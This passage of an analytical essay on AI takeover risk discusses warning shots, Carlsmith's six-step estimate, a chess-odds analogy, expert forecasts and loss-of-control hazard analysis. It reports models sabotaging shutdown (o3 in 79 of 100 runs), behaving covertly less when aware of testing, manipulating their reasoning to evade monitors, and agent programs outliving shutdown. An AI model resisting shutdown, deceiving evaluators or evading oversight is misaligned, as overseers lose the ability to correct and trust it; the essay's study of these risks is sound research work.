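Developers can measure capability before an incident occurs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science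 problems and write code, so a model might become much more dangerous without its loss changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. These figures would be harder to dismiss than an anecdote. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

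### Will there be a warning shot?

Many people hope that a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, will persuade the world to act in time. There is good reason to expect one, because companies run huge numbers of agents and will build clumsy ones before skilful ones. If different models judge their chances of success differently, the most impatient or overconfident will act first, and one bad judgement is enough to expose the problem. This is less true of copies of a single model, which are likely to make the same judgement.

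An event can also change minds without killing anyone. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but such a step may do little to slow research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted one class of models in August, the compute going to that class fell by a further 59% within a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models, according to the company's figures.

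People can also explain a warning away. IST complained that most analysis of the summer's incidents was either very alarmist or played them down heavily. Amodei admits that the attack is "easy to dismiss" as one company's failure. That reading has some merit, since early failures usually have an ordinary explanation, such as the poor test security in this case. In a Palisade Research experiment that IST cites, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and clearer instructions made such behaviour less common. Some readers will take this as evidence that the AI resists being switched off, while others will blame a badly worded prompt.

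Developers naturally train against bad behaviour when they see it, which may also hide the warning signs. The training may remove the motive, or it may only teach the model not to show it, and the two results can look the same. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a related danger, in which a model that thinks "aligned" thoughts but has to meet very hard objectives can learn to bend those thoughts until they justify what it wants to do. OpenAI has tried not to train on its models' chains of thought, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there.

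Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning as a protection. The models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which, unlike the reasoning, the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more of it without putting it into words.

The remaining signs are harder to interpret when models recognise tests. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Passing a test is then weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model passes half the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 11%. If it passes 90% of the time because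 it recognises the test, a pass lowers their estimate only to about 18.5%.

Even then, a failed test is strong evidence of misalignment, since a well-aligned model would fail only 1% of the time. But the models most likely to fail are those that can't tell they are being tested or don't think to hide their misalignment. People may therefore get most of their warnings from less capable systems, and fewer as systems become more dangerous.

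## Can the risk be estimated without knowing the path?

The evidence so far mostly concerns single steps in a takeover, such as escaping from a test environment, finding chips to run on or doing without human workers. Some researchers think that judging how a contest between people and a far more capable AI would end doesn't require predicting these steps. Others won't accept an estimate of the risk until someone states the steps.

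### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On a web page accompanying the book, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare such an AI to Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs. They could not predict Stockfish's moves without playing as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will be easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

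Someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves that produce it. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but nobody can work out all their consequences, and a stronger player knows more of them. If the chess engine Stockfish makes a move that looks like a mistake, a weaker player should assume it is probably better than it looks.

The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, turns this confidence into a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's:

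expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

We can calculate a player's expected score from the gap in ratings, without knowing any of the moves. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%. The best programs are about 700 points ahead of the best people, which gives the programs an expected score of about 98%.

### Games with a piece missing

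The calculation assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. An AI attempting a takeover would probably start with far fewer resources than humanity, so a better comparison is a game that the program starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Independent programmers have adapted it for such games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs their versions on his home computers.

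Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which the program started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master (the rank below grandmaster), and they could win prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, although it moved quickly and played up to 12 people at once. Kaufman estimates that an international master rated about 2,400 would score 50% against Leela without a rook. If Leela gave up only a knight, its equal would be a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600.

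The best chess programs are rated about 3,500, so in an even game they could expect to score 99.8% against a player rated 2,400. Playing without one rook would lower that expected score to roughly 50%.

Leela also does better when its opponents have less time. In fast games without a rook, it performed at a rating of about 2,900 against leading grandmasters, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. When its opponents had even less time, Leela's performance rating was over 100 points higher.

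Leela's results are better than some people expected. An earlier forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, valued a pawn at about 200 rating points and concluded that an ordinary grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero (rated about 3,500) if AlphaZero started without its queen. Yet in fast games against Leela without a queen, a person now needs to be nearly as good as an international master to break even. Leela does this well partly because the people who adapted it trained it for these games, so a program can learn to play well from a losing position.

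Chess thus partly supports both sides of the dispute. A much more skilful player can overcome a large disadvantage, but not every disadvantage, and the limit depends on how long the opponents have to think. The four unknowns about a takeover are also mostly about resources and time. Access, compute and physical leverage are like the AI's pieces, and the speed of the institutional response is like the clock. But nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for having no factories, whereas chess players have measured how many rating points a rook is worth.

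Some differences between chess and a takeover favor the AI, and others favor people. A chess program can't gain extra pieces before the game by being helpful, while people may give a helpful AI money and authority for years without knowing that they are in a contest. An AI could also make moves that nobody has thought of. However, Leela's opponents could not win the prize if they used a chess program, while people defending against an AI would have other AI systems to help them. Programmers also built Leela to win at chess, whereas an AI might never try to take over, and the chess argument only addresses what would happen if it did.

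### What a claim without steps leaves out

By itself, the claim that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity can't be tested beforehand, because no observation would count against it. It provides no threshold for concern, since there is no equivalent of a chess Elo rating to measure an AI's lead over humanity. It also provides no basis for estimating a date, since it includes nothing that has to happen first. The claim that "an AI could run 10,000 copies of itself on rented chips for a month without detection" is much narrower, but people could test it, set a limit by it and estimate when it will become true.

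The broad claim could still be correct. People often correctly predict that a company will fail without knowing which creditor will bring it down, but they have seen many companies fail, and no one has seen an AI takeover.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two sides. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published eight months before he warned about swarms, he rejected the idea that AI will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that companies train a model on a great variety of tasks and power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and then does so in the real world at people's expense. Amodei objects that this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, tidy theories about how models generalise from their training often turn out to be wrong. He thinks this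 one assumes a model with a single narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

He still considers the danger real, because models develop many strange behaviours and some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might act out the robot rebellions it has read about, take a moral rule to a murderous extreme or conclude that the world is a video game it has to win. He writes that for this more moderate argument "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

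Yet Amodei says that much stronger government action would depend on better evidence of imminent danger and on "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules" that might work. The two views are compatible because a vague but credible danger can justify research and testing, which cost relatively little, while legislators have to specify what a law forbids.

His criticism annoyed people who are more worried than he is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of attacking a weak version of their argument. Mowshowitz replies that power is useful for almost any goal, so it makes no difference whether an AI has one goal or many. He adds that an AI that followed moral rules or tried to be virtuous could also decide that it ought to become more powerful. He expects the messy psychology of today's models to matter less as they become more capable, much as people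 lose their early quirks when they master a skill.

Mowshowitz is right that a variety of goals offers little protection by itself. But power can be useful to an AI without being worth the risk and other downsides of seizing it, as Carlsmith's comparison with the employee who could steal $10 million shows. Researchers also have to study models to find out how consistently future ones will pursue their goals. Both men agree that a takeover could happen but disagree about how likely it is, which neither argument can settle without numbers.

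### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known numerical estimate comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
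| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| A version that won't seek power is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| AI systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

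Carlsmith's six steps together give a chance of about 5% of an existential catastrophe by 2070. A takeover needs only the first five steps, which give 5.4%, because the sixth is a judgement about how bad the result would be. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Most of the uncertainty about the path falls in the fifth step. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. To get from there to permanent rule, AI systems would have to gain control of infrastructure and human labour, and keep it while people fought back. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans. He points out that people have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less and been used less than he would have predicted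 in 1950. But correction might fail if AI improved too fast, if safe systems performed worse than unsafe ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until a crisis gave them a chance to act.

If the fifth step has a 10% chance instead of 40%, the total falls to about 1.3%. If it has an 80% chance, the total rises to about 10%. Changing any other step by the same proportion would affect the total equally, but the fifth matters because informed people could defend almost any number for it. Someone who thinks AI needs its own factories and expects governments to act quickly might say 10%, while someone who expects armies and companies to depend on AI by then might say 80%.

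The first two steps look much less uncertain than they did in 2022, since companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long projects. If both had already happened, Carlsmith's other four figures would give a total of about 10%. A fair update would also have to account for the new evidence since 2022 about alignment and about how institutions respond.

Carlsmith warned against relying on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had broader doubts, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

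### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky has called this kind of estimate the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and describes three ways that multiplying the probabilities of many steps could mislead.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. The chance of early damage, and the chance of then failing to contain it, are each 10% in a careful world and 70% in a careless one. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in would give each event a 40% chance and multiply to get a 16% chance of both. But early damage would be strong evidence that the world is careless, so the chance of failing to contain it would rise to 62.5%. The correct chance of both is 0.4 × 0.625, or 25%.

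The number of steps can also affect the answer. Many people are reluctant to say that anything is more than 90% likely. If they assign 90% to each of ten steps, the combined probability is about 35%. If the same story is split into 20 steps and they still assign 90% to each, it falls to about 12%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument in three steps, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

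Finally, the conclusion could be true even if one of the steps never happened. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore regards his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned systems seeking power, including much of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

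Breaking an argument into steps can still be useful, because some events require many things to happen and a single overall guess can hide that. Forecasters can also fix the first problem by asking how each step, if it happened, would change their estimate of the next.

### Several paths at once

Carlsmith's calculation describes a chain, in which every link has to hold. If there are several separate ways to reach the same outcome, the arithmetic works the other way. Suppose that there are three paths to takeover, each with a 4% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

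1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 11.5%

If all three paths succeed or fail together, the chance is only 4%, so anyone who argues from the number of paths has to know what the paths have in common.

Misalignment is the most obvious common cause, since most of the paths need AI systems that would take power if given the opportunity. Amodei argues that it could affect many systems at once. AI systems may vary much less than people do, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may come from a few base models. A flaw in one system could therefore be present in most of them. This also weakens the idea that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check. Paths can share other causes, such as a government that is slow to respond or a monitoring tool that every company buys.

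The table shows how much this matters. Each path has a 4% chance in every row, but the rows differ in how much of that chance depends on a common cause, such as widespread misalignment.

| Chance of the common cause | Chance that each path then succeeds | Chance that at least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 8% | 50% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 100% | 4.0% |

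In the first row, proving one of the paths impossible would lower the total from 11.5% to 7.8%. In the fourth row, it would lower the total only from 5.0% to 4.8%, because the other two paths would almost certainly work if misalignment were widespread. In that case, disputes about particular paths matter less than the dispute about alignment.

These calculations treat each path's success as a matter of chance, but an AI could choose among the paths. Suppose exactly one of ten paths is open and people have no idea which. Each has a 10% chance of being the open one, so a sceptic could fairly call every story unlikely, yet an AI that could tell which path was open would still succeed. As in the chess argument, people could therefore be confident of an outcome while doubting every account of it. But the argument holds only if at least one path is open and the AI can find it. If the AI had to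 search by trial and error, its failures would probably expose it.

### What experts estimate, and why they disagree

The published estimates vary enormously, and they often concern different events.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in global risks, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |
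| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | 10% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the forecasting tournament that produced the first two rows. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Veiga reported the estimate in the last row, which Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic. It is far higher than it looks next to the others because it covers only a decade. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would become about 54% by 2100. None of the figures is an estimate of the risk of takeover itself.

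The middle two rows come from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and wanted to know why forecasters disagreed so much. The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, and were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

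The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. The researchers tested four explanations for why the groups still disagreed.

Misunderstanding didn't explain the disagreement between the groups well, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their risk estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own reckoning, answering even a question like this would close only about a twentieth of the gap between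 the groups. Tests and incidents since 2023 have moved the answer closer to "yes", so by that reckoning they should have narrowed the disagreement only slightly.

Expectations about the longer term explained more. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether it would remain hard to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last two are questions about the path. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

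The fourth explanation was that the two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

A commenter on the study pointed out that the worried group thought survival, rather than extinction, needed a long chain of events. The group's summary of its own view began with the idea that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depended on five independent safeguards and each had a 90% chance of holding, people would survive only 59% of the time. So part of the disagreement is about which outcome needs the long chain. An AI would have many chances to fail if it had to gain access, compute, factories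 and obedience, but so would people if they had to align every powerful system and contain every escape.

Another commenter thought it was a bad sign for the worried group that their arguments barely moved people who had good forecasting records and less of a personal stake in the answer. That is reasonable, but skill at predicting events a year ahead may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. The study was also small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so its medians are a poor guide to what experts in general think. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

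Newer surveys are designed to separate some of these disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave separate forecasts for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population from any cause and for those caused directly by AI. Many of the questions also specify how fast AI progresses, so a person's answers can show whether they doubt that AI will advance quickly or doubt that it would do such harm if it did.

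Such questions need careful wording. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the text after readers complained.

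### Separating ignorance from evidence

A single percentage also hides how much the forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to illustrate this. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, their best guess at the chance of rolling a star might be one in three, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

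Lohn calls the first limit belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The second is plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Here belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them measures ignorance, and it closes as the person sees more sides. For AI catastrophe, almost all the evidence is still missing, so the gap is wide.

Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0. That expert claims to know a lot and thinks a catastrophe is mostly implausible. Another expert who says 25% might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The probability is the same because the evidence for a catastrophe is still a third as strong as the evidence against it. But this expert knows almost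 nothing and can hardly rule anything out.

The distinction would have helped in the study of disagreement. A sceptic's 0.12% could reflect strong evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe, or just a habit of giving low odds to anything that has never happened. Lohn's method has a drawback, though. A minister who hears that the answer lies between 0.1% and 99.7% still has to decide what to do, and will probably ask for a best guess.

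### Looking for hazards instead of probabilities

Engineers often have to make a system safer before they know how likely it is to fail. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that STPA suits AI because an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. They want to use it for both sudden and gradual losses of control.

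Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these errors. Because they work backwards from the loss, they don't have to guess the AI's plan first.

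Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried this on an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They had considered estimating probabilities step by step, as analysts do for cyberattacks. But they found no agreed sequence of steps, no past catastrophes to count and no mature tests of how models tend to behave.

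One error they examined is a safety team shutting down an agent only after it has done harm. The alert might be stuck in a queue, or the team might understand the problem but have to wait for approval. Even a quick shutdown could fail, because programs the agent started might keep running or other systems might already have used its code. With help from a language model, the researchers produced about 250 such scenarios and checked them. The list was too detailed to use, so they had a second copy of the model sort the scenarios into about 30 general types, few enough for a company to realistically compare with its own procedures.

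The researchers also used a related method to study how good safeguards decay. At their imaginary company, the same policies shape how engineers instruct the agent, what it may do, how people review its code and how the company monitors it. Over time, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change makes sense alone, but they all weaken control. Suppose that four safeguards each miss one problem in ten. A company that assumed their failures were independent would multiply the four rates and expect one problem in 10,000 to get past all of them. If the safeguards have come to miss the same problems, the true rate is one in ten, a thousand times higher.

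The list of scenarios has gaps. The language model may have skewed it, other analysts would have drawn the diagram differently, and the method for studying decay assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues add that their framework doesn't yet cover groups of agents or systems that improve themselves, and that nobody knows whether it would work for superintelligence.

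Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their scenarios, because that would require records of incidents, alerts and reviews that AI companies don't publish. A company with such records could start to estimate how often its staff would stop an agent too late, which would help with Carlsmith's fourth step. But their analysis covers only what happens inside the company, and no company has records of what would happen in the fifth step.

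## Which safety work depends on the path?

Nobody has records of how a struggle for permanent control would end, but funders, companies and governments still have to decide which safety work to pay for. Some of that work would help however a takeover began, and some would be almost useless if the takeover followed a path the work wasn't designed for. For example, better security around a model's weights would not stop thousands of firms from handing their decisions to AI, and a law that kept people in charge of those firms would not keep a model from copying itself.

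### What helps on which path

The table sorts takeover paths into four groups. "Inside the developer" covers a system that gains power on its developer's own computers, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. "Escaped copies" run on hardware the developer doesn't control. "Power-seeking in the economy" is Christiano's cascade, in which widely used AI systems stop cooperating during a crisis. "Gradual loss of influence" covers cases where people lose their say without any AI seizing power. The ratings are rough judgements based on what each path requires.

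| Safety work | Inside the developer | Escaped copies | Power-seeking in the economy | Gradual loss of influence | Helps on most paths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | **Yes** |
| Securing weights | Little | Strong | Little | Little | No |
| Monitoring deployed agents | Strong | Some | Strong | Little | **Yes** |
| Tracking compute | Some | Strong | Little | Little | No |
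| Cyber defence | Some | Strong | Some | Little | **Yes** |
| Protection against pandemics | Some | Some | Some | Little | **Yes**, modestly |
| Emergency planning | Some | Strong | Strong | Little | **Yes** |
| Reforms that keep people influential | Little | Little | Some | Strong | No |

Alignment research addresses more paths than other safety work does because most paths depend on misalignment, though humans could gradually lose influence without it. Even if researchers solve alignment, Stix and colleagues want other precautions against malfunctions, including rules on acceptable uses, testing before release, constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

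Securing model weights and tracking compute help mainly against a copy of an AI that escapes its developer's control. They do less against a system that already runs its developer's research, because that system has the weights and chips it needs.

Cyber defence and protection against pandemics work even if nobody knows which AI is attacking, or whether the attacker is an AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Such measures would weaken the extinction threat that RAND found most plausible. They would do less to prevent a takeover, because an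 AI could gain control without using a pathogen.

Food is an unusually easy place to start emergency planning. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, though no state has acted on their findings. He also recommends security measures based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around. Faced with these, an AI would have to rely on methods more likely to fail or expose it, such as persuading people.

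Reforms for a gradual transition are the least developed. Two candidates appear in *AI Preparedness* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. One is to make tax systems less dependent on wages, so that governments can still pay for public services if AI displaces workers. The other is to give citizens better ways to influence decisions. Taiwan has used the online platform Polis to find agreement on 26 national issues, and the think tank reports that 80% of these led to government action. That is encouraging, but Taiwan's government still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers, and a government that didn't might be less responsive.

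Five kinds of safety work help on most paths, but four of them do little about a gradual loss of influence. A funder who chose only from these five would therefore provide almost no protection on that path.

### Three invented programmes

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three programmes. Programme X helps mainly if the takeover is sudden, Y mainly if it is gradual, and Z equally in both cases. The figures are invented. The averages depend on the chance that a takeover, if one came, would be sudden.

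| Programme | Cut in risk, sudden path | Cut in risk, gradual path | Average cut if sudden has a 60% chance | Average cut if sudden has a 30% chance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 5% | **20%** | 12.5% | 25 points |
| Y | 2% | 30% | 13.2% | **21.6%** | 28 points |
| Z | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | **15 points** |

The average for X at 60% is:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

Regret is the difference between how much the funder's choice reduces the risk and how much the best choice for the actual path would have reduced it. If the funder picks X and the path turns out to be gradual, X cuts the risk by 5% when Y would have cut it by 30%, so the regret is 25 percentage points. Z has the smallest worst-case regret because it is never more than 15 points behind the best choice.

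When the chance of a sudden path is about 47%, X and Y each cut the risk by 16.8% on average, which is still more than Z does. So a funder who chooses by average risk reduction will never choose Z, whatever the chance of a sudden path.

Z may not be the best hedge. If the funder can split its money equally between X and Y, and half the money buys half the effect, the split cuts the risk by 16% on the sudden path and 17.5% on the gradual one, more than Z does on either path. Splitting looks better still if the first money spent on each option achieves the most, as it often does in research.

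But a half-implemented programme sometimes achieves almost nothing. If an emergency shutdown system covers only half of a country's data centres, an AI might just use the other half. The Centre for Future Generations warns about its own proposals that "partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results". Where that is true, a programme like Z is the safer choice.

### Averages or regret?

Averaging is the better rule when there is real evidence about the odds, and when the funder is one of many, so that others may cover the path it neglects. Minimising the worst regret can also give strange results. If the chance of a sudden path were only 1%, Y would cut the risk by almost 30% on average, but a funder using that rule would still choose Z and give up half of that reduction.

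The regret rule's choice can also change for no good reason. If a fourth programme, W, cut the risk by 45% on the gradual path and did nothing on the sudden one, Z would fall 30 points short of W on the gradual path, while Y's largest shortfall would still be 28 points. The rule would therefore switch from Z to Y, although neither programme had changed and the funder didn't want W.

Limiting regret makes more sense when the probabilities mean very little, the decision is hard to reverse, or people who disagree about the odds have to agree on a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think this applies to AI policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of AI risk are only personal judgements because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on.

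They add that it is uncertain whether a policy will help or harm, and by how much, since restrictions on AI might make catastrophe more likely, and that people disagree about how to value liberty or the lives of future generations. They therefore prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

This is a strong objection to precise estimates, but many decisions don't need precision. In the example, the funder only has to judge whether the chance of a sudden path is above or below 47%. A funder who is confident it lies between 60% and 90% can choose X without settling on a number. If the plausible range runs from 20% to 80%, comparing averages doesn't clearly show which option is better, and the funder has good reason to care about the worst case.

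### What research into the path would be worth

If the funder could learn the path in advance, it would always choose the right specialised programme and cut the risk by 30%. Without that knowledge, and with a 60% chance of a sudden path, its best choice cuts the risk by 20%. Knowing the path would therefore increase the reduction by 10 percentage points, or by half.

Real research would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a study identifies the right path 80% of the time, whichever path it is. A funder who followed its advice would average:

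0.6 × (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%) ≈ 24.6%

The study is worth about 4.6 points. If the programmes' effects shrink in proportion to their budgets, the funder could spend up to about 19% of its money on the study and still come out ahead.

Research that can't change the decision is worth nothing to this funder. If a study could at most move the chance of a sudden path from 60% to 50% or 70%, X would still be the best choice on average. A study can also take too long to be useful, as a five-year study would on a path that takes two years.

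The most useful questions are therefore those whose answers could soon change many people's plans. One is how strongly each advance in AI speeds up the next. Another is whether people take back authority from AI systems after small failures, or just patch the systems and carry on.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in itself. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, depends on news stories and so reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. They recommend funding research on how attackers actually use AI, and collaborations between researchers who disagree. They also want officials to consider whether each AI policy will make evidence easier or harder to get. By that standard, open models have an advantage because anyone can study them, but closed models make it easier for developers to see how people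 use them.

### Testing policies against several futures

Governments can look for robust policies without assigning probabilities, by asking how each policy would perform in several different futures. The Centre for Future Generations has done this for Europe in unusual detail. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set out five scenarios:

- Plateau, where progress slows and useful but limited AI spreads widely
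- Big AI, where a few companies dominate
- Arms Race, where the United States and China compete for strategic advantage
- Diplomacy, where an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation
- Takeoff, where AI automates its own development

To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether powerful open-weight models exist. Each factor could be true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

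The think tank then assessed more than forty policies and narrowed the list to twenty. Evaluators scored each policy for urgency, political and practical difficulty, and performance across the scenarios, and picked their ten favourites. AI-powered cyber defence, for example, was rated critical in Arms Race and Takeoff and still valuable in Plateau. Research to protect models against misuse was critical in Plateau, where open models spread, but less urgent in Big AI, where companies already restrict them.

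The exercise is a useful warning against preparing for a single future, but its results are hard to apply to takeover. The scenarios describe technology and geopolitics, and many of the policies are meant to make Europe more competitive. Expanding Europe's computing infrastructure, for example, may do that without making a takeover less likely. The ratings also use words instead of numbers, so the difference between "valuable" in one scenario and "critical" in another could be small or as large as the gap between 2% and 30%.

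The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it thought cases of misuse were more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. A restriction on open models will therefore tend to look better in this test than it would across the full range of futures.

The British government uses a similar method. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, updates a set of scenarios that departments have used to stress-test their policies. It presents them as tools for exploring uncertainty, not as predictions.

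### Measures that work against each other

Some measures reduce the risk on one path and increase it on another. Concentrating compute in a few large data centres, for example, would give governments fewer places to monitor and an escaped AI fewer places to hide. A single developer with a long lead might also have more time for alignment research. But whoever controlled those data centres would have enormous power, and so would an AI that had won their trust, like Agent-4.

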